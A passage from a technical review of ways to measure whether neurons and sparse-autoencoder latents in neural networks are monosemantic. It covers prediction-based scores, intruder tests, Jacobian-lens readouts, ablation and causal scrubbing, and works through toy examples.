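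The tests were applied to variational autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress images into a few numbers, including designs meant to give each factor its own number. For a well-known design on pictures of simple colored shapes, the matched neurons alone scored 19.9% after adjustment for guessing, while the small network reached 99.8% from all the neurons. Removing the matched neuron lowered the score by only 8 points. Some of the remaining information may be duplication, since a knockout test cannot distinguish duplication from XOR. But a linear probe on all the neurons reached only 79.0%, so a weighted sum of activations doesn't recover all of the information.

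The single-neuron test also predicted how well the representations supported recognition of new combinations, such as a familiar shape in an unfamiliar size. Its correlation with accuracy on that task was 0.85, compared with 0.57 for the mutual information gap and 0.49 for DCI.

### Features that nobody labelled

Synthetic images come with a complete list of factors, but natural images and text do not. Filus and Pokuciński, in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, name the need for outside labels as the main limitation of both the separability score and the Feature Monosemanticity Score. Collecting labels takes effort, but the more basic problem is that a score can only reflect the concepts in the test.

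If the example set contained only the birds and the food, Neuron B would average 0.45 on birds and 0 on food, and its selectivity would rise from 0.56 to 1.00. Its precision as a bird detector would also be perfect. The neuron would be just as entangled, but the data would contain no evidence of it.

Including unlabelled inputs can reveal a second feature. If the cars were present but unlabelled, B's responses to them would count as false alarms for "bird", and a researcher could find the second feature by looking at those images. Gurnee and colleagues found out about the compound-word neurons and the section titles this way. The method works when the second feature is common enough to appear in the data.

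A random sample of text may not contain a rare feature that the neuron also detects. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If each accounts for half of that, a random sample of 10,000 tokens has a 61% chance of containing no mention of Los Angeles. The unit could then pass as a clean Socrates detector. A larger sample would catch this case but could still miss a rarer feature. For the French neuron, Gurnee and colleagues recommend reading the strongest activations in text where French is not expected, which means searching for a second feature without knowing what it is.

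## View three: a clean neuron can be predicted from a short description

A researcher can study a neuron without starting from a list of labels, form an idea of what it responds to, and then predict its activation on new inputs. On this view, understanding a neuron means being able to say when it will fire, so accurate predictions are evidence of understanding. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) borrow from Wittgenstein the idea that we can find out whether someone has understood something by setting them a task that requires understanding it.

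Using understanding to measure cleanness also assumes that a single feature is easier to understand than a mixture. If so, a neuron for elephants should score higher than a neuron for both elephants and balls. This is plausible, but the gap may be small because people can learn to predict two things at once.

### People as predictors

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people can predict the activity of 767 units from nine image networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then saw two new images and picked the one that they thought activates the unit more. About 30 people judged each unit. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

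The main question was whether scale makes units easier to predict. It might, because a larger network has more room to give each feature its own neuron. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither more parameters nor more training images helped. People scored around 80% on every network, and slightly lower on the newer designs than on GoogLeNet. Units that fire rarely were no easier to predict either, which is another reason to doubt kurtosis as a sign of a clean neuron.

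The 80% figure comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's activations across ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the images from less extreme points, starting with the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply. Units that scored well on the easy version did not necessarily score well on the harder ones.

The easy version can also fail to separate a mixed neuron from a clean one. Suppose a neuron fires on all birds and all cars. The nine strong examples will include both, so anyone can see that a new car matches them better than a plate of food does. People could score close to 100% on this neuron, as they could on a pure bird detector.

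### Replacing people with image similarity

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. For each new image, they take its average similarity to the strong examples and subtract its average similarity to the weak ones. The margin is the first new image's result minus the second's, where the first is the one that really activates the unit more. The score is

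score = average of σ(margin / 0.16)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. (The paper multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing, but that would keep every score below 0.66, and the reported scores reach 0.99.)

The scores correlated with the human results at 0.80 for individual units, where noise in the human data limits any method to about 0.82, and at 0.98 for network averages. The scores were also used to predict which untested units in two networks people would find easiest and hardest, and results from 236 new participants matched the predictions. This is stronger validation than most metrics of this kind have received.

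It validates the score as a substitute for people, however, so the score has the same weakness as the easy task. Suppose again that two images have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a category and 0.1 if they do not, and that the weak examples have nothing in common. A bird detector then scores 0.99, and a neuron whose strong examples are half birds and half cars scores 0.90. Across 835 real networks, the average unit scored between about 0.80 and 0.91, so a neuron with two unrelated meanings could easily score higher than a typical unit.

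Two other results fit this reading. An untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to color. An exploratory comparison showed no systematic difference between a layer's original units and the latents of two kinds of SAE, although SAE latents had far higher MS scores in the study by Pach and colleagues.

### Explain, simulate and correlate

Language models can also make the predictions, and they can work from a written description instead of examples. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure at OpenAI, using GPT-4 to study the neurons of the much older GPT-2 XL:

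1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then gets only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. This is the simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

To apply this to the example neurons, suppose birds 1 and 2 are flying, birds 3 and 4 are perched, and the simulator predicts 1 for every image that fits the description and 0 for the rest.

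| Description | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "birds" | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| "cars" | −0.57 | 0.50 | −0.48 |
| "flying birds or cars" | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

With the right description, the entangled neuron B scores exactly as well as the isolated neuron A. Neuron C also scores well because its weak activations barely affect the correlation.

Most explanations scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The score depends on who or what writes the explanation, as well as on the neuron. OpenAI's announcement of the work reported that more capable models wrote better explanations, that GPT-4 still did worse than people, and that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples and revised its explanation.

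An explanation with a high score can still be wrong about many inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all inputs that fit the explanation and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that it also measures the wrong thing for SAE latents. These are inactive almost all the time, so whether one fires matters more than how strongly.

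Two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing, can replace simulation. In detection, a language model is given the description and a short passage, and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the unit. A description that names the right tokens but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so comparing the two scores helps show what the description missed. Both tests include passages where the unit doesn't fire, so they penalize descriptions that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow.

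The result depends on which examples the describing model is given. Given only the strongest activations, it tends to write a precise description that fails on weaker ones, while examples from the whole range may lead it to write something so broad that it hardly describes the neuron. An entangled neuron can cause this trade-off, but so can a clean neuron with noisy weak activations.

### Finding the intruder

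*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) disputes the assumption that a clean unit must have a meaning that fits into a few words. Paulo and Belrose count a unit as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and tell which inputs activate it. Their test is to pick out, from five short passages, the one that does not activate the unit. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. In each question, the four activating passages come from the same tenth of the unit's activation range, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

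Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 SAE latents from a small language model. They averaged 65%, and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. They then compared these scores with automated ones for the same latents:

| Automated method | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Language model finds the intruder | 0.84 |
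| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Similarity in a text embedding | 0.48 |

The first row has an advantage because the model and the people did the same task. The other figures are also rough because there were only 56 latents, and the true correlation for detection could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The last row is a version of the reference-embedding approach, and its correlation is low partly because the tiny embedding model is not very sensitive to which token activates the latent.

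The intruder test penalizes entangled units only mildly. Suppose a unit fires equally often on two unrelated topics, the intruder concerns a third, and the participant picks whichever passage matches none of the others. If the four activating passages split two and two, or all concern one topic, only the intruder stands out. If they split three and one, which happens half the time, two passages stand out and the participant has to guess. The expected accuracy is 75%, which is higher than the average accuracy for latents in the study. With three unrelated topics, it is still 56%.

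People may also disagree about what the passages share. Klindt and colleagues give the example of "apple", "orange" and "android". The intruder is "android" if the theme is fruit and "orange" if the theme is operating systems. More examples would usually make the theme clear, but a unit with a subtle theme can fail the test because a more obvious theme distracts the participant.

In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different part of the activation range. If a clean latent only marks whether something is present, its weak and strong examples should look alike, and accuracy should stay near the 20% expected from guessing. A language model reached 51% when the four passages came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest tenth. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the latents cannot be both clean and all-or-nothing. Some may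 be clean but graded, while others may resemble neuron C, with a meaning that is clear when they fire strongly but vaguer when they fire weakly.

### Would the same unit get the same score twice?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same SAE latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, so 1 means that a latent always gets the same score and 0 means that the scores reveal nothing stable about it. (Estimates can fall slightly below 0.) The first figure in each cell is for latents from Pythia-160M and the second for latents from Apertus-8B, a larger language model.

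| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The top row is the most worrying, because the scores should not depend on which examples are drawn. For simulation and detection, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random lists would. A researcher who uses either score to choose latents for closer study may be choosing almost at random.

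Averages were much steadier. Mean detection scores for Pythia, for instance, stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing whole sets of units, but the differences between three SAE designs were mostly small, and the designs' ranking changed from one metric to another.

Reliability can be low even when measurement errors are small. If all the latents are about equally easy to describe, small errors will change their ranking. Native neurons, which van der Ben and colleagues did not test, may vary more in this respect. Averaging over several draws would improve reliability. By the standard formula for combining repeated measurements, detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75, which the team counts as good.

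### GPT-5.4 rates 100 neurons and 100 SAE features

A pilot study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared native neurons with SAE features in DINOv3. For each unit, an image generator produced four realistic pictures that strongly activated it. GPT-5.4 named the concept the pictures shared and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly they showed it. A rating above 2.5 counted as a success.

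| Units | Average rating | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| 100 SAE features | 2.90 | 74% |

The gap is large and in the same direction as the MS results. But GPT-5.4 only judged whether four pictures seemed to have a theme. It did not have to predict anything, and it did not see what else activates the unit.

The two samples may not be comparable either. Zhou and colleagues describe both as random, but GPT-5.4's average of 2.90 matches its average in their main study, where it rated 100 features drawn from those with high activations. If these are the same features, part of the gap could come from how the team selected them.

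The success rates also depend on the rater. In the main study, four people rated the same generated pictures of SAE features, and their average scores ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. A generous rater and a strict one could therefore report very different shares of clean units, even if they ranked the units in the same order.

### Clean neurons that are hard to describe

A low score is weak evidence of entanglement, because a description can fail even when the neuron has a single meaning. OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons may represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. The intruder test partly avoids this problem because participants can recognize a pattern without naming it, but they still have to be able to see the pattern.

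The describing model may also be given the wrong evidence. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE latent that makes the network produce words about reputation. It fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those passages have no simple property in common, so its detection score was only 0.6. A description of the latent's effect on the output would have been short and accurate. Other latents depend on a long stretch of text, and a describing model given 32 tokens at a time cannot find the pattern.

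Because of these failures, a high prediction score is more informative than a low one. If a short description of one concept predicts a neuron well across a wide range of inputs, that is good evidence that the neuron is clean. When none of the descriptions tried works, the neuron may be entangled, or a better describer might find one that does.

### "Birds or cars"

A high score is good evidence that a neuron is clean only if the description names one concept, because the correlation does not penalize a description such as "flying birds or cars" for naming two.

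One remedy is to penalize long descriptions. A simple version subtracts a little from the score for each word. A more principled version adds the information needed to write the description to the information needed to correct its errors, and a smaller total is better. Either would favor A, whose description is a single word. But length is a poor measure of how many concepts a description contains. "Bank" is one word and covers both lenders and riversides, while a curve detector needs several words to specify one orientation.

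Another remedy is to score each part of the description separately. For neuron B, "flying birds" alone scores 0.63 and "cars" alone scores 0.50, but together they score 0.98, so the description needs both parts. For neuron A, "birds" already scores 0.98, and adding "or cars" lowers this to 0.57. A researcher could count how many parts a neuron's description needs before its score stops improving.

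However, the count depends on where one concept ends and the next begins. Someone could split neuron A's description into "flying birds" and "perched birds" and find that it needs both. A person or model therefore has to judge whether the parts belong together, which is the original question of whether a neuron's triggers are related.

A describer can also remove the "or" by finding one concept that covers both subjects. If both cars are moving, "things in motion" fits every image that activates neuron B and none of the others, and it also scores 0.98. B might be a clean motion detector that looked entangled because the images had been sorted by subject, or the phrase might fit these eight images by coincidence. Testing inputs that fit only one of the two descriptions, such as a running horse and a parked car, would show which.

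## View four: a clean neuron plays one role in the computation

Embeddings, labels and descriptions all judge a neuron by what makes it fire. In a language model, a neuron that fires also adds a vector to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The neuron's output weights fix the direction of this vector, and the activation sets its length and sign:

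contribution = *a* × **w**

where *a* is the activation and **w** is the vector of output weights.

A neuron with confusing triggers can have a simple effect, as with the SAE latent that promotes words about reputation whatever the passage. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a neuron's function first and treats the similarity of its triggers as secondary. The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then groups these circuits into "modes". They argue that seemingly unrelated responses may turn out to share a regularity once someone understands the computation they support.

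### What defines a clean unit

The 2026 workshop paper *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* gives this view its sharpest statement. Its five criteria are that a unit

- fires on a coherent set of inputs;
- reliably detects a particular concept;
- has a short description in ordinary language;
- plays a single causal role in the network's computation;
- cannot be split into smaller components.

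The paper argues that only the last two criteria define monosemanticity. In its more careful wording, the unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe properties that help people understand a unit. Coherent triggers and reliable detection seem to fit best as evidence, and a short description as an aid to understanding.

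Neuron B, which fires on two flying birds and two moving cars, shows why the causal condition matters. If later layers use B only to decide whether something is moving, it corresponds to one variable, motion. But if one later neuron combines B with a feather detector to recognize birds, and another combines it with a wheel detector to recognize cars, splitting B into a bird part and a car part would improve the explanation. B's activations are the same in both cases, so no measure computed from them could tell the two apart.

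Under the condition about splitting, whether a neuron counts as clean depends on what we want to explain. InceptionV1's dog-head neuron combines left-facing and right-facing heads. Splitting it would help explain how the network represents pose but would add little to an account of how it recognizes dogs. The neuron can be clean at one level of detail and mixed at another, so anyone who calls it clean should specify the level.

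Identifying a network's variables can also be hard. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), a philosophical study of representation, argues that what a structure represents depends on the algorithm the system runs, because the algorithm determines which variables there are to represent. If the rules for matching a network to an algorithm are too loose, they allow almost any claim about what a unit represents.

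### The case for a cheap test

Researchers who need a score for every neuron will probably object that this definition is of little use to them. The single-pass algorithm of Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues computes MS on 50,000 images in under a second. By contrast, removing each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons in turn and running the network on 1,000 passages each time would take about 307 million runs, whereas recording every activation would take 1,000. The definition also seems to require already knowing the network's computation, which many researchers want to work out by finding clean neurons.

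This is a good reason to screen neurons with scores that take little compute, but those scores don't measure the property itself. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* makes the same distinction about its own test, which measures how much an explanation improves predictions of a unit's activity over an uninformed guess. It calls the improvement checkable evidence of monosemanticity, though neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A sensible compromise is to compute the screening scores for every neuron, run causal tests on a random sample, and report how often the two agree.

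Causal evidence also takes less computation to gather than it used to. A gradient estimates how much a small change in each neuron would affect the output, and one backward pass gives the estimate for every neuron at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to trace circuits made of ordinary neurons. They found that these circuits were as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control one grammatical behavior.

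### Reading a neuron's output vector

Reading a neuron's output weights takes even less compute. The older method multiplies **w** by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron promotes. This method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. But as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, the residual stream has no built-in coordinates, so a layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits later computation.

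The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adds a correction for what the later layers do:

1. Take the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and one token position, and calculate how a small change to it would alter the final layer at that position and every later one. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
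2. Average these matrices over many prompts and positions to get a single matrix, **J**_ℓ.
3. Multiply the neuron's output vector by **J**_ℓ and then by the unembedding matrix **W**_U:

token scores = **W**_U **J**_ℓ **w**

The averaging has to be done only once per layer. After that, reading a neuron takes two matrix multiplications and no text.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to revisit the case against neurons. Their first example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

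In this type of network, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second weighted sum, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The neuron adds opposite vectors for the two signs, or poles. The John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds −**w**, and reading **w** would give the wrong tokens.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

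*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) picked neurons by their triggers and their J-lens readouts, then used those neurons' output vectors to steer a model's behavior. The vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods. This is good evidence that the readouts describe real effects, at least for neurons picked for a purpose.

### Is the John neuron clean?

The John neuron looks entangled when judged by its triggers but clean when judged by its output. It would probably count as entangled under Barez and colleagues' definition if switching it off lowers both the model's chance of naming the tool and its chance of naming the evangelist.

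Under the two conditions in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, whether the neuron is clean depends on how the rest of the network uses its output. If later layers use it only as a vote for the name "John", the neuron represents one variable, and splitting that variable into a software John and a biblical John would explain nothing more. If some later component uses the output differently in the two cases, the split might help.

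The disagreement is about whether a clean neuron needs a single label for what triggers it or for what it outputs. Predicting when this neuron will fire requires a list of at least two subjects, while describing what it contributes to an answer requires only a name. Neither label can replace the other, and a result from measuring outputs does not refute one from measuring triggers.

### "At once" and "ever"

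Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure does not measure the share of neurons that are entangled, because a neuron that never contributes two concepts at once may still contribute two at different times. For example, a neuron might add "winter" when its activation is positive and "John" when it is negative. It never adds both at once, but it still needs two labels.

A neuron's role can vary less within one pole, because the neuron adds a vector in the same direction every time. If that direction mixes two unrelated concepts, the neuron adds both whenever the pole fires. But later layers may use only one of them in a given context, so the neuron's role can still vary.

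The figure is also a share of cases, and the share of neurons could be quite different. For example, suppose the cases are a random sample of firings and mixed poles fire a tenth as often as clean ones. Mixed poles could then make up about 9% of all poles but only 1% of firings.

"At once" is the right standard for tracing how a model produced one answer, because each neuron in the trace needs only one interpretation for that answer. Giving each neuron a permanent label requires the stricter standard, and the 1% figure is little evidence of how many neurons meet it.

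### What the readout can miss

The J-lens ranks single tokens. Barez and colleagues point out that many meaningful concepts take several tokens, and a neuron's second concept might be one of these. They also report that the readouts are most informative in the middle of a network, at about 38% to 92% of its depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readouts are noisy, and later ones collapse towards the model's output. If the same range applies to the 32-layer Llama model, the John neuron is near the upper end.

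Averaging is a more basic limitation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that a Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes around one particular activation, and that the J-lens averages these local effects over prompts, tokens and positions. If a neuron's output promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally strongly in the other half, the average is zero and the word disappears from the readout. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites a related result that the J-lens is more likely to find directions whose effects stay consistent across contexts. A neuron with one consistent role and one context-dependent role could therefore appear to have only the consistent one.

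The average can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

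Spurious tokens could make a clean neuron look mixed, while multi-token concepts and averaging could do the opposite. It isn't clear which error is more common, so the 1% figure needs a check that doesn't rely on reading tokens.

### Ablation specificity

One test is ablation, in which a researcher sets a neuron's activation to zero, or to some neutral value, and measures what changes. Ablating a clean neuron should impair the network's handling of only one concept. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf explain why in *Superposition Without Interference?*: for interventions to be reliable, changing one feature should not substantially alter the effects of the others.

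Ablation specificity puts a number on this. It is the effect of the ablation on the target concept minus its average effect on the other concepts:

specificity = Δ_target − average of Δ_other

where Δ is the fall in accuracy on a concept. Suppose that neurons A, B and C belong to an image classifier and that ablating each one has the following effects, in percentage points:

| Neuron removed | Birds | Cars | Food | Specificity for the worst-hit concept |
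|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| C, if the network ignores its weak activations | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| C, if the network uses them | 40 | 10 | 5 | 32.5 |

A measure like MS penalizes weak activations whether or not they have any effect. Ablation adds a test of that effect, as the two rows for C show. In practice, weak activations often seem to do little. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of a Qwen language model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. But that figure is for the model as a whole, and the weak activations of a particular neuron could still matter.

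Subtracting an average creates the same problem as in class selectivity. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and two unrelated ones lose 40 points each when a neuron is removed. For either one, the average effect on the other 999 classes is 0.04, so the specificity is 39.96. Subtracting the largest effect on any other class would give 0, which describes the neuron much better.

The formula can also mislead when effects have opposite signs. If accuracy falls by 10 points on the target class and rises by 10 on every other class, the formula gives 20, although the neuron changes accuracy by the same amount on every class. Using the absolute value of each effect would again give 0.

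The replacement value can also change the result. In the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues tested, fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero, so they used zero throughout. Neither value is obviously right for a neuron whose usual activation is far from zero.

### Do selective neurons matter more?

An older dispute shows that judgments about a neuron's role depend heavily on which effects a researcher counts. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from trained image classifiers and compared the resulting increase in loss with each unit's class selectivity. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Highly selective units were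 also no more important than others in an ImageNet network.

They also found that networks trained to memorize shuffled labels relied more on individual units than networks trained on the true labels did. They concluded that strong performance may not require selective units, and suggested that networks that generalize well do not depend on them.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong outcome to measure. A unit that detects one class in a thousand can hardly affect the average, even if that class depends on it. The paper confirmed that removing one unit does little overall damage, but it found that selectivity predicts damage to a specific class reasonably well. Removing a selective unit can also lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged, as *On the special role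 of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) recounts.

Measuring accuracy on single classes helped less in another analysis. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) compared each unit's selectivity with its largest fall in accuracy on any one class. The correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

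Redundancy may explain part of this, since a perfectly clean detector can have a specificity of 0 if it has a duplicate. Removing many units together is a fairer test. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that such experiments suggested selectivity is mildly beneficial. Shone and Dunlap found similar redundancy in language models, where they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong.

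Even a perfect ablation study shows only what a trained network relies on, not what it needed in order to learn. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos instead added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized class selectivity. Making units less selective did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it, while making them more selective lowered it. However, selectivity does seem to be important for learning in the early epochs (passes through the training data), according to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*.

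Class selectivity is a poor stand-in for cleanness, so these experiments don't show that clean neurons are unimportant. In CIFAR-10, a neuron that detects only fur would fire on cats, dogs, deer and horses, so its class selectivity would be only about 0.5. Training a network against selectivity might preserve such neurons or even encourage them. The experiments are better evidence against using class selectivity as the only criterion for choosing which neurons to study.

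Bocini (2025) makes that case directly in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a thesis from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard Medical School. He examined ten neurons in a version of CLIP, each associated with a concept such as puppies, sailboats or Arabic text. He measured selectivity by how well a neuron's activations separate images of the concept from other images. He measured causal impact by switching the neuron off, then doubling its activation, and recording how far the network's final vector moved relative to its length.

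All ten neurons had a selectivity of 0.999 or 1.000, but their causal impact ranged from 0.08 for the mushroom neuron to 0.31 for the fashion-model neuron. Without Bocini's rescaling, these values correspond to average shifts of about 9% and 37%. Selectivity therefore could not distinguish neurons whose effects differed by a factor of about four.

Bocini had chosen neurons with high selectivity, which partly explains the lack of variation. The causal score also measures the size of an effect, not its specificity. It uses only images of the neuron's own concept, so a neuron that had an equally large effect on unrelated images would score just as well. Bocini proposes averaging selectivity and causal impact with robustness to image changes and agreement with human judgments. Without the human part, the average correlated at 0.33 with those judgments, which is far from statistically significant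 for ten neurons (*p* = 0.35).

### Causal scrubbing

Ablation removes everything a neuron contributes, whereas causal scrubbing removes only what should be irrelevant if a hypothesis is true. Causal scrubbing can therefore test a specific claim about a neuron. For example, if a neuron distinguishes prepositions from other words and does nothing else, its activation on "under" should be interchangeable with its activation on "between".

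Huang, in *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, tested this claim on GPT-2 small. He first imagined a perfect preposition neuron, which outputs 1 on every preposition and 0 on every other word, and picked the ten real neurons whose activations correlated best with it. For each neuron, the test then had three steps:

1. At each position in a passage, replace the neuron's activation with its activation on a random passage that has the same kind of word there, either a preposition or a non-preposition.
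2. Run the rest of the network and measure how much its output changes.
3. Repeat with replacements chosen entirely at random, and compare.

The result is the share of the random damage that matching the words avoids:

recovered = 1 − (change with matched replacements / change with random replacements)

A neuron that fits the claim perfectly would score 100%.

Huang first measured the change by the model's loss on 10,000 short passages, and the results were erratic. For two of the neurons, random replacement improved the loss. Loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token, and a neuron's output can raise or lower that probability. He then used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the replacement. By this measure, matched replacements changed the predictions less than random ones for all ten neurons,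 and the share recovered was highest for the three neurons that had correlated best with the imaginary one. Huang considers ten neurons too few to establish a trend.

The three example neurons show what the score rewards. Suppose that the output changes in proportion to the square of the change in activation, and equally so for every image. The share recovered is then:

| Claim | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
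|---|---|---|---|
| It distinguishes birds from everything else | 97% | 0% | 92% |
| It distinguishes flying birds or cars from everything else | 1% | 97% | 4% |

Under this assumption, the share recovered is the square of the correlation between the neuron's activations and a simulator's predictions of 1 or 0. In a real network, scrubbing is a better measure than that correlation because it weights each activation by its effect on the network's output. If swapping C's weak responses didn't change the output, C would score higher than 92%.

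Neuron A scores below 100% because it fires more strongly on some birds than on others. Neuron B passes easily once the claim contains an "or", just as it did with written descriptions. Huang suggests looking for a combined claim that lists everything a neuron responds to, which would establish "perfect polysemanticity".

Scrubbing also tests only which distinctions the neuron passes on, not how the network uses them. A neuron that responds identically to every preposition would score 100% even if one later circuit used it to parse grammar and another used it for something unrelated. To detect the two uses, a researcher would have to block the neuron's output to one circuit at a time and see which behavior changes.

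## How neurons are chosen for inspection

Huang's ten neurons were the closest matches to a perfect preposition detector in a model with almost 37,000 neurons. Choosing the closest matches was a sensible way to test a claim about prepositions, but it can't show how common such neurons are. The same caution applies to every metric, because a score of 0.9 is impressive for a neuron picked at random but much less so for the best of 10,000. It also matters which of the neuron's activations the researcher looked at.

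### What each way of choosing can support

A random sample supports a claim about a whole layer, such as "30% of these neurons are clean". The claim's precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the layer's size. If 30 of 100 random neurons are clean, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. If 120 of 400 are clean, it is about 4.5.

Picking the top-ranked neurons shows only that some neurons score highly. The main table in the preprint by Pach and colleagues gives the highest MS (the average similarity of a unit's images, weighted by co-activation) for each layer and SAE. For one SAE design, the best latent in layer 11 scores 0.61 when the SAE is as wide as the layer and 1.00 when it is 64 times as wide. But the wider SAE has 65,536 latents instead of 1,024, and the top score in a larger group tends to be higher even if the typical score is the same. If scores followed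 a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.19, which is typical of the study's SAEs, the extra latents alone would raise the expected maximum by about 0.2. Average scores are better evidence of whether wider SAEs have cleaner latents.

Klindt and colleagues wanted to avoid cherry-picking when they compared neurons with directions from a clustering method. They ranked both by the Interpretability Index (the similarity of the images that activate a unit most) and showed those images for one unit at each of five quantiles, so readers could see poor and middling units as well as good ones. But one unit per quantile is very few. Several random units from each fifth of the ranking would also show how much units with similar scores differ.

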